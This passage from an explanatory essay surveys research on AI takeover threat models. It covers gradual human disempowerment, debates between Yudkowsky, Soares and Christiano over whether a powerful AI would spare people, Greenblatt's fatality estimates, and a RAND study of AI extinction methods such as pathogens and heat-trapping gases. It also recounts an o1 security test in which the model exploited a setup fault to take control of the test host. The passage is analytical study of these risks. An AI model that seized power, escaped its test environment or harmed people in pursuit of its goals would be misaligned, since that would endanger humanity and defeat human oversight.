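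If the machines cannot repair themselves at all (A = 0), the human population does not go to zero. As it falls, people can restore fewer systems, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. A smaller AI population does less harm, and people recover. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which the helpful share of AI stayed at 20 per cent, below the 32 per cent humans needed. Humans declined, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered, and the machines began to multiply again.

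Even this protection is limited. The simulation tracks population size on a logarithmic scale, so the population can keep falling without ever reaching zero, but a real population reduced to a few hundred scattered people might not recover. The result also holds only if the machines depend totally on humans. In another set of simulations, where machine lineages could partly repair themselves and a larger human population could repair more machines, the outcome depended on luck. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs with the same starting point, people gained enough influence within ten human generations for their population to keep growing. Early failures helped people by slowing the machines down while the human population grew.

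### What the model assumes

The model is theoretical and uses no data on real populations. Nobody has a record of failures that destroy every copy that people do not restore, so the failure rate is a guess. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose, assuming no self-repair. The helpful share was high enough for human survival in 2.4 per cent of the combinations, and in 36 per cent when humans also paid rewards worth 20 per cent of output. These percentages reflect the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival.

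Whether the model predicts extinction depends heavily on its equation for human growth, which assumes that self-directed AI activity harms people but does not explain how. The harm could be pollution, lost farmland or violence, which would affect population in very different ways. The equation also assumes that the human population would grow without AI, but in more than half of all countries, women already have too few children to replace the population.

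The insurance argument also works only if copies in the same lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of the same model may well behave alike, and if they all act together, the lineage can no longer spread its risk and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. The argument simplifies restoration too, because a company that repairs a model's shared software restarts every copy, including the unhelpful ones. People therefore choose between model families more often than between copies.

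Lo and Zhao mostly assume that lineages reach the best mix immediately, but in their simulations of what happens after controls end, lineages took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close. The machines in the model do not plan, whereas capable machines might anticipate what people would reward or try to influence the people making the decisions. AI systems also supplied several of the mathematical derivations, which Lo and Zhao say they reviewed.

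### Gradual disempowerment

People might also stop maintaining the skills they need to control machines. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao show that as AI breakdowns become rarer, individuals gain less from keeping abilities that don't depend on AI, even though society may need those abilities to enforce its rules. They compare this with a broader argument about economies, states and cultures in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

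Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People steer such systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they cannot run without human work and thought. The researchers think this second influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI replaced people in enough roles, both kinds of influence would weaken. This could happen even if each AI system did what its user asked.

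Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Businesses cater to people largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, people would lose those wages, and businesses would produce for whoever had the money instead. Firms that insisted on human approval for every decision would fall behind competitors that didn't. Employers would also avoid payroll taxes and workplace rules by using software. Once people expected a skill to lose its value, they would stop learning it and companies would stop teaching it, which would speed up the replacement of workers.

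Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which encouraged them to build schools and extend the vote. Even dictators need police who will obey them. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, but an automated army might never do so. The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to bargain with the people it governs.

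Rentier states support only part of the argument. Qatar's citizens have little political power despite generous pensions, which suggests that people can lose influence without losing income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so established institutions can survive a change in the government's source of revenue. But both countries still need human officials, police and soldiers, so neither shows what a government would do if it didn't need people.

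Ideas have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would disappear if machines could create, spread and respond to ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm so far is small. Machines helped to spread Sydney, but it still needed people, and it spread partly because they found it entertaining.

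The outcome could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, or absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot reliably obtain necessities. Absolute disempowerment could happen because land prices rise, or because suppliers stop maintaining the networks that bring people food when other customers pay more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this into a sequence for risk managers, in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose paid work, and they cannot afford to survive. Most of its safeguards come late in the sequence and involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

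### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to support everyone else would only shift the problem to the state, because citizens who live on state payments have no taxes or labour to withhold, while the state can withhold their income. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read and believe. Redistribution therefore does not restore citizens' bargaining power, but it does not follow that governments would abuse their advantage. That would depend largely on whether voters could still remove them.

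A related hope is that institutions would keep one another in check, with governments restraining companies and public opinion restraining governments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence between institutions can be harmful as well as protective. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. This is a good reason not to rely on checks and balances, but they did eventually work against tobacco, at a time when people were still voters, workers and jurors. Many governments now tax tobacco heavily and restrict its advertising.

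People might notice what was happening and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave this out. He says they treat technology as the force that drives society, and include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. He expects conflict, political movements and countermovements, with AI spreading at different speeds in different places. What people believe about AI could matter as much as what it does, as when a rumour starts a run on a healthy bank. The largest disruption might come from a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect transformative AI.

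Jedlička is right that a steady slide towards powerlessness, with little organised opposition, would be unusual in history. But he overstates how much the argument omits. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and claim that it would be hard to sustain because companies and states that gave up the advantages of AI would lose to those that didn't. They also describe the kind of self-fulfilling expectation he asks for, in which people stop learning skills they think machines will take over. His mechanisms could also work in either direction, since a backlash might produce lasting limits on AI, or fear of a rival country might speed up its adoption. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but doesn't show that a better outcome is likely.

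When people lose control also depends on what counts as control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if unreliable AI disrupts the food supply. This could happen with systems far below superintelligence. People can also lose control of details while keeping control of what matters more to them.

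To detect a loss of human control, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture it produces. High figures would show that people had delegated a great deal, but not necessarily that they had lost control. Members of a pension fund, for example, may choose none of its investments and still be in charge if they can dismiss the managers. People could test their control more directly by occasionally overruling an automated system and checking whether they get the result they asked for.

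## Whether powerful machines would let humans live

If AI systems took over and people could no longer overrule them, no government, army or market could force them to spare anyone. Whether people survived would depend on the machines' goals and on how much they would have to give up to leave people alive. Researchers who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree about how many people it would kill. Their estimates range from about half the population to practically everyone.

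### Complete indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, argue that an AI with no interest in humans would destroy them as a by-product of its industrial expansion. They describe how on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the question *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* The AI starts on Earth, where it could boil away the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into space probes. Later it would surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson swarm, leaving little sunlight to reach Earth.

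Waste heat from machine industry could kill humans long before anyone finished a Dyson swarm. Civilisation now uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machine industry doubled that use every year, it would match the absorbed sunlight in less than 13 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, so the Earth would have to radiate about twice as much as it does now. A planet's radiation grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so that temperature would rise by about 19 per cent. The Earth's average surface temperature would go from 15°C to roughly 70°C. This assumes that the energy comes from nuclear reactions or from collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, but they would take light from plants.

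An indifferent AI might also burn the plants. Living things contain roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter, which if burned would release about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half. That is a small gain, but Soares argues that the AI would take it as long as the fuel was worth more than the effort of collecting it. The AI could use energy from both the forests and the Sun.

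Machines could cause people to starve even without superintelligence or a Dyson swarm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which humanoid robots become common in the late 2020s, win legal rights and soon outnumber humans as workers, customers and voters. Farming then earns less than covering the land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Pollution that harms living things but not machines builds up. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and the machines kill violent protesters as pests. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of farming.

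Critch and Tsimerman offer this as an example of extinction that nobody intends. The starvation fits that description well, although the killing of protesters does not. The land that feeds one person could power nearly three H100 chips, which would be reason enough for landowners who cared only about income to stop growing food.

All these outcomes require machines that keep expanding. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts could take them and stop. Yudkowsky thinks developers would not settle for such an AI. If one escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another. A single ambitious AI would be enough for expansion to continue, just as people who stop working after earning a million dollars do not prevent others from becoming billionaires. Even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its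 work. And an AI with a hundred goals would keep expanding if more energy could always serve at least one of them a little better.

Yudkowsky also cites a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a bug in the test setup kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found a second fault, which let it control the system running the test. It then started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

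This was impressive persistence on an assigned task, and training on harder tasks will probably produce more of it. But it is weak evidence that AIs would want unlimited resources. Stockfish, a chess program that Yudkowsky gives as another example, defends every pawn but has never tried to acquire more computers. His stronger argument is that if many AIs share power and some of them want to expand, they will do so unless the others stop them.

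### What it would cost to spare people

People who expect machines to leave humans alone often point out how large the Solar System is. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

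Human bodies need far less energy than it would take to light the whole planet. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes about a hundred times that much energy in sunlight, because crops store little of it.

An AI may lose more from delay than from giving up energy. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so in a year an AI would lose about 3/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, of the galaxies within reach. The table converts each loss into the same share of Arnault's fortune.

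| What the AI gives up | Share lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output | $77 |
| Sunlight for wholly edible crops for eight billion people | 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output | 4 cents |
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output | Less than a twentieth of a cent |
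| One year of expansion | 1 part in 5.5 billion of the reachable galaxies | $31 |
| One month of expansion | 1 part in 66 billion of the reachable galaxies | $2.60 |

The first three rows overstate what an AI that spread to other stars would give up by letting humans survive, since the Sun would then be a negligible part of its resources. The delay would still reduce everything it could ever reach by the same share.

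Sparing the Earth would also take some engineering. A collector halfway between the Sun and the Earth would orbit the Sun in about 129 days, so a gap in the swarm would not stay in line with the Earth by itself. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat the planet unless they aimed it elsewhere. The If Anyone Builds It website says an AI could probably solve both problems, but only if it made the effort.

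Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Of the options he considers, keeping the Earth intact would take the most resources, but still probably less than a billionth of all the machines could ever reach. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less. On the figures above, an AI would lose a billionth of the reachable galaxies by waiting five and a half years, and a trillionth by waiting two days. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore choose the uploads and keep no biological humans.

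### Slight concern

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in a reply to Soares that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People would collectively spend far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing strangers, or to show respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would therefore outweigh the resources at stake.

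Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody buys something merely because it is cheap. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones at home takes almost no effort, but hardly anyone does it, and few people leave sugar for the nearest anthill. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them. There are many more ways than that to spend $77, so he would be very unlikely to pay for any particular one.

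They are right, but Christiano had not claimed otherwise. Both sides think that an AI with no concern for people, and no other reason to keep them alive, would kill them, and that enough of the right kind of concern would save them. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have any such concern.

Christiano's main evidence is human behaviour. Humans, the only example of a highly intelligent species, care a little about creatures that have no power over them. He thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting such creatures. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well.

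He adds that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to acquire one that favours people. Suppose an AI has 1,000 independent preferences, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of including some concern for living people. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If each has only a one in a million chance, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether an AI's preferences would be independent.

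Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents: people's ancestors had to trade favours, lived mostly among relatives and allies, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Machines have a different history, so he sees almost no chance that they would become kind in the same way. Christiano answers that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because another kind of mind could lack some of them and have others.

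He found a different objection more persuasive. Evolution shaped human motives mostly before people were clever enough to work out when kindness would not benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Training could therefore remove kindness wherever it lowered the AI's score. Christiano notes that this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

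The way humans treat animals gives some reason to expect that machines would care slightly about people, but it also shows how little such concern can achieve. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, although most people would prefer animals not to suffer. They would probably give up a billionth of their income to prevent this suffering, but they will not give up meat. If machines cared about people to the same degree, people would be safe only while sparing them required the machines to give up almost nothing.

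### An edited humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (also on their book's website) that even an AI that wanted to preserve people might not preserve them as they are. Conservationists who could redesign nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children or the larvae that eat other animals alive. Such an AI might similarly alter people to better suit its other preferences.

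An AI's concern for what people want could also go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares give three examples, as illustrations rather than predictions. An AI that granted every wish might grant the first wish for everybody's destruction. Another might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They think most kinds of slight concern would end badly.

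Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a small amount of concern for everything people value from concern for only some of it. An AI that valued everything people do, but cared more about its own projects, might give them a small and pleasant future, while an AI that valued only part of what people do could ruin even a large one. If it cared about everything except novelty, for example, it would repeat the best possible day forever. They warn that an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time does not necessarily care 95 per cent as much as a kind person would.

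Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. Someone who tried to help creatures that could talk, and found that they hated the result, would normally try something else, without needing a complete theory of what was good for them. An AI that took people's objections seriously could similarly avoid doing anything they considered as bad as death.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, doubted that such respect would survive long reflection. He thought a far more capable mind might see no reason to favour people who happened to be alive over beings it could create and would like better. Christiano replied that humans would probably keep some of their kindness to existing creatures even after long reflection. During the exchange, Soares came to think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them.

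### Races, impatience and insecurity

An AI could lose much more by sparing people if it has to compete with other AIs. Suppose two AIs own equal amounts of industry, which doubles every month, and one stops expanding for a month to protect people. The other then has twice as much, and the share of the AI that paused falls from a half to a third. With ten equal AIs, its share would fall from a tenth to a nineteenth. If all of them paused, they would lose almost nothing as a group.

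Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by all agreeing to wait, if each could check that the others had stopped. Soares expects a single AI to win so quickly that there would be no long struggle over resources. If he is right, the winner would have no rival to keep up with, and people's survival would depend much more on its goals.

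Impatience would have a similar effect. If an AI valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of all it hoped for by about 0.4 per cent, which is about four million times a billionth. Even at a discount of 0.0012 per cent a year, a month's delay would reduce that value by one part in a million. But Redwood Research points out that an impatient AI has less reason to attempt a takeover whose benefits lie far in the future, and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

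An AI might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. People and organisations rarely do tiny tasks unrelated to the rest of their work, because each takes some attention and planning. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely in a machine already managing an enormous industrial project.

An AI's slight concern for people would protect them least during the takeover itself. If killing most people raised the AI's chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent, the killing would be worth 1 per cent of everything the AI hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth of it. Weaker AIs have more reason to kill people, because stronger ones can win without doing so. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, especially if there were many rogue AIs and one of them stood to benefit from a pandemic. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies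 might spare people to keep their support.

After an AI takeover, the people who had built one superintelligence might build another. Soares argues that killing them would be easier than making sure they never did. But supervising them might also take few resources. Ten H100 chips for every person alive would draw 56,000 gigawatts, about 1.5 parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. If ten chips were enough to supervise one person, a secure AI could prevent a rival without killing anyone.

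### Payment by distant parties

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. In the simplest case, the AI would expand through space and meet an alien civilisation that wanted humans to survive. An AI that expected such a meeting might keep people alive to trade, or it might keep only scans of their brains.

Other versions of the idea do not require the parties to meet. In acausal trade, two parties that can never communicate each predict how the other will behave, and each does the other a favour because it expects the other to do the same. For example, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, there may be branches of history in which people kept control of their machines. Those people could use some of their resources for whatever the AI in this branch wants, if they predicted that it would spare the people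 here.

They could also run simulations of AIs that believe they have just taken over, and reward the ones that spare people. Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". A real AI could not be certain that it was outside such a simulation. Let p be the probability it gives to being inside one, R the reward for sparing people and C the cost of doing so, with R and C measured as shares of everything the AI hopes to gain. Sparing people is then worthwhile if

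p × R > C.

If the cost is a billionth and the reward a thousandth, p has to be only slightly more than one in a million.

Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care whether species like humans survive. Sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny fraction of these beings could offer the AI enough in return. But the AI would also have to care about such offers, and he does not assume that it would.

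Soares objects that distant benefactors would have countless other things to buy. An AI might as easily be paid to build giant gold obelisks, and he doubts that humans would outbid every other cause. He accepts that an AI might sell stored minds to aliens, but says people would then owe their survival to the aliens' compassion, not their own bargaining power. Habryka adds that people in other branches can pay only if some of them succeeded in controlling AI, so the harder AI is to control, the fewer of them can pay.

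Outside parties could also give an AI reason to harm humans. Greenblatt mentions that somebody might threaten to hurt people to extract concessions from those who care about them. This could be worse for the victims than death, though he considers it unlikely. The whole discussion depends on guesses about what beings nobody has met would want, and on a decision theory that an AI might not share.

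### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combined these considerations to estimate that, if AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent and the expected share of living people who would die would be about 50 per cent, or some four billion. He called his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. His starting figures are all personal judgements, but he gave enough of them for readers to retrace the calculation.

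He began with industrial expansion. He thought there was perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, including the prospect of payment. He first put the chance that such a motive would not be enough at 20 per cent, then reduced it to 15 per cent because he saw a 30 per cent chance that the AI would have a much stronger motive. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. Raising this slightly to allow for AIs that do not want to expand quickly leaves about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

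| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die; about 30% of people die on average |
| A motive to kill or forcibly alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

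If these causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. That makes extinction about 22 per cent likely, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds 26 percentage points of expected deaths to the 25 from extinction, for a total of about half the population.

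The second row of the table is low because Greenblatt doubts a machine would have strong wishes about the particular people now alive. Such wishes could arise because humans feature heavily in an AI's training, but he thinks an AI that reflected on them would probably come to prefer something less specific.

His totals depend on whom he counts as dead. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. His 25 per cent figure understates the chance that biological humans die out, because he does not count people who willingly become uploads, even if everyone does so and no biological humans remain.

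The estimate depends most on the 85 per cent chance that a motive exists. A reader who commented on the Redwood Research notes thought there was no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little. They gave about 1 per cent to preferences left over from training, 1 per cent to trade with people in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent to dealings with aliens. Replacing the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation with 12.5, the midpoint of the reader's range, reduces the chance that a motive exists and is enough from 72 to 11 per cent. No experiment has established which figure is more reasonable.

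A later critic thought the outcome would be far more extreme in one direction or the other. People who saw the oceans warming would fight, so an AI would have to destroy them or lose. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. The critic compared this with aircraft accidents, which usually kill nobody but often kill everyone on board when they are fatal. AIs might also behave irrationally, so a calculation about galaxies would be a poor guide to their behavior.

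This critic's forecast covered futures with and without an AI takeover. It gave a 29 per cent chance that AI leaves no humans or only a tiny captive remnant, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent. The critic expected a takeover to kill about 89 per cent of people. That figure follows if takeovers happen only in the first two outcomes and half the population dies in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89 per cent. But a takeover could also kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected death toll from a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent of people.

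The argument about resistance is persuasive if the machines expand slowly, because people would see it coming. It is weaker if the machines already control every weapon and factory, because people might be unable to threaten them. Greenblatt thinks the precise number should make little difference to what people do now. Even if everyone survived a takeover, people would have lost control of their future.

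### The difficulty of killing everyone

A hostile AI would struggle to kill everyone deliberately. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a study of how it might try and described the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an attempt could succeed and did not consider whether an AI would make one.

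Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill all humans. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, too few to hit all of humanity's scattered population directly or to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places that would burn most, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team considered disease a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent to leave fewer than 8,000. A combination of designed pathogens might come close, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

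Ordinary climate change would also leave survivors, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic that factories make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. An AI would have to organise their production without international monitors noticing.

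According to Scientific American, to succeed by any of these methods an AI would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep working after society collapsed, to find the last survivors. That would be hard as long as no machine industry can maintain itself without people. Vermeer concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and that none of his scenarios could happen by accident.

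Sienicki and Sienicki agree that extinction and catastrophe need separate arguments. People live in many different places and conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

An AI could take power without killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day. Once an AI had full control, it would no longer need to hide its actions or persuade anyone to help, and it could spend centuries looking for survivors.

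The RAND team also studied deliberate killing by particular methods, so Vermeer's remark about accidents does not cover machines that overheat the planet while making something else. His findings support Greenblatt's low figure of 5 per cent for extinction during the takeover, but are much less relevant to Greenblatt's 15 per cent for industrial expansion, which could make the whole Earth uninhabitable without the machines having to find anyone.

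## Humans kept in reserves, zoos and museums

A machine civilisation that chose to keep humans alive would also choose how many to keep, where they lived and how much they could decide for themselves. Keeping 5,000 out of eight billion people would prevent extinction but save only one person in 1.6 million.

### Kinds of reserve

In the most generous version, humans keep the Earth and most of the machines are elsewhere. An article in The Conversation predicts that in a million years some humans will still look much as they do now, though in smaller numbers. They will need less land for farms and cities, so much of the planet will return to wilderness. Trillions of artificial minds will run in data centres in the Sahara, and still more in orbit around the Sun. The article compares these humans to the Amish, who live in a traditional way that is made possible and protected by the United States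 around them.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes several arrangements that give people less control. His "benevolent dictator" is an AI that openly runs the world and gives people nearly everything they want. People can move between sectors with different ways of life, but the AI limits births and bans weapons and rival superintelligences. His "protector god" is an AI that hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It prevents disasters through small interventions, such as arranging for a future dictator to die of a stroke, and otherwise lets people feel they are in charge.

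Tegmark's "zookeeper" AI keeps at least a minimal breeding population and provides food, safety and enough variety to make people interesting to watch. He expects their lives to be less fulfilling than they could be, because people today design zoos more for the visitors than for the animals. In another version, an AI whose designers told it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy confines them to a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs.

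| Arrangement | How many people | Territory | Freedom | Do they know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth as a reserve | Fewer than now, perhaps still millions | Much of the planet | They run their own communities | Probably |
| Protector god | Everyone | The whole human world | They run their own affairs, with secret interference | No, though some may suspect |
| Benevolent dictator | Everyone, with limits on births | Sectors with different rules | Wide, within rules they cannot change | Yes |
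| Happiness factory | A billion or more | One large enclosure | Very little | Perhaps not, if the virtual reality is good enough |
| Zookeeper | Possibly a few thousand | An enclosure | Very little | Yes |
| A display | A handful | A room or a small habitat | None | Either |

Tegmark's "gatekeeper" does not belong in the table because it would stop people from building another superintelligence but do nothing to prevent human extinction.

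People kept unaware of their situation are worse off in some ways. To stay hidden, the protector god must allow some suffering it could prevent. Tegmark compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who let some German attacks go ahead so that Germany would not realise they were reading its messages. The AI must also hold back technology that people could not plausibly have invented. People who do not know they have a keeper, like those in Bernal's zoo, also cannot ask for better terms.

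### Motives for keeping people

In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps humans because it is curious about them, as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Machines might also want scientific information about humans, feel some attachment to their creators, or keep humans in case they find a use for them later. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity will want humans around.

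In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI that loves symmetry would keep humans. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make symmetrical things such as car wheels. But they argue that an AI could rearrange the same atoms into something far more symmetrical. Even if it had an odd taste for human symmetry, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies cheaply. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat similarly put hens in cages and bred meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk.

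*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to truth and beauty. It argues, in response to people who expect an AI to value the variety of human opinions, that an AI could design minds that differed from each other far more than people do and used less energy. Human help may even make results worse, as in chess, where a person working with a program now plays worse than the program alone.

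The argument is strong against any motive that treats people as a means of producing something else, but weaker against a collector's motive, because museums keep original objects even when visitors could not tell them from copies. A machine that wanted real descendants of the species that built it would have to keep actual humans. However, it would need only a few of them and would not have to make them happy.

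Keeping humans as insurance would not require many people either. If 5,000 survivors increased by 2 per cent a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 720 years. A machine that could wait that long could therefore keep only a few thousand people, or store genetic records and keep nobody.

Scientific interest might justify a larger population, since researchers could learn little about how nations behave from a few thousand people in an enclosure. But a researcher may also want to experiment on them. Of these motives, only attachment to people themselves gives a machine a reason to care how their lives go. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, shares Christiano's view that AIs might pick up a little of this concern from people. It compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would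 not want to destroy if they could save it safely and with few resources.

### What happened to animals that humans displaced

Humans have had this kind of power over other species for tens of thousands of years. About half of all species of very large animals disappeared between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, soon after people reached the animals' habitats. Changes in climate probably contributed to some of these losses. Tegmark notes that humans have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct and killed most of the animals in the other three.

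The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes all seven species of non-human great ape as endangered or critically endangered. Some small groups have done well under protection. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes in central Africa increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 in 2016, partly because tourists pay to see them. Rwanda charges most foreign visitors $1,500 for about an hour with the animals. A neighbouring subspecies, Grauer's gorilla, lives in an area of armed conflict and has lost more than half its numbers since the mid-1990s. Human curiosity has helped save the few hundred gorillas that visitors can reach, but it has done little for the rest.

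American workhorses and mules had nearly disappeared by 1960. An industry survey counted about 6.6 million horses in the United States in 2023, although it used a different method from the old farm censuses. Most are now kept for riding, racing and showing. Out of affection and for sport, people therefore keep far more horses than a minimal breeding population would require, but owners decide which horses may breed and where they live.

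Some animals and plants have survived only because people looked after them. Smith, Abeli and colleagues (2023), in *Extinct in the Wild*, traced 95 species that had lived only in zoos, gardens, seed banks or similar places at some time since 1950. By 2022, 12 had returned to the wild, 11 had died out and 72 were still in human care. Collectors had caused some of the losses by taking the last wild specimens of rare African cycads for the garden plant trade.

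Even keepers who wanted these species to survive often looked after them badly. Half of the 30 animal species with available figures had fewer than 500 individuals, and most lived at four or fewer institutions. An earlier analysis of American breeding programmes found that zoos carried out only 20 per cent of recommendations to breed particular animals. Today's Socorro doves descend from 17 birds that a collector took to California in 1925. The species had vanished from its native Mexican island by the 1970s and still lives only in captivity. Smith and colleagues concluded that captive care can prevent extinction only temporarily.

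*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* draws a more hopeful lesson from how humans have treated other species. The species that people have recently let die out were mostly expensive or difficult to save, while a superintelligence would need only a small share of its resources to save humans. Factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful, but a superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to farm them.

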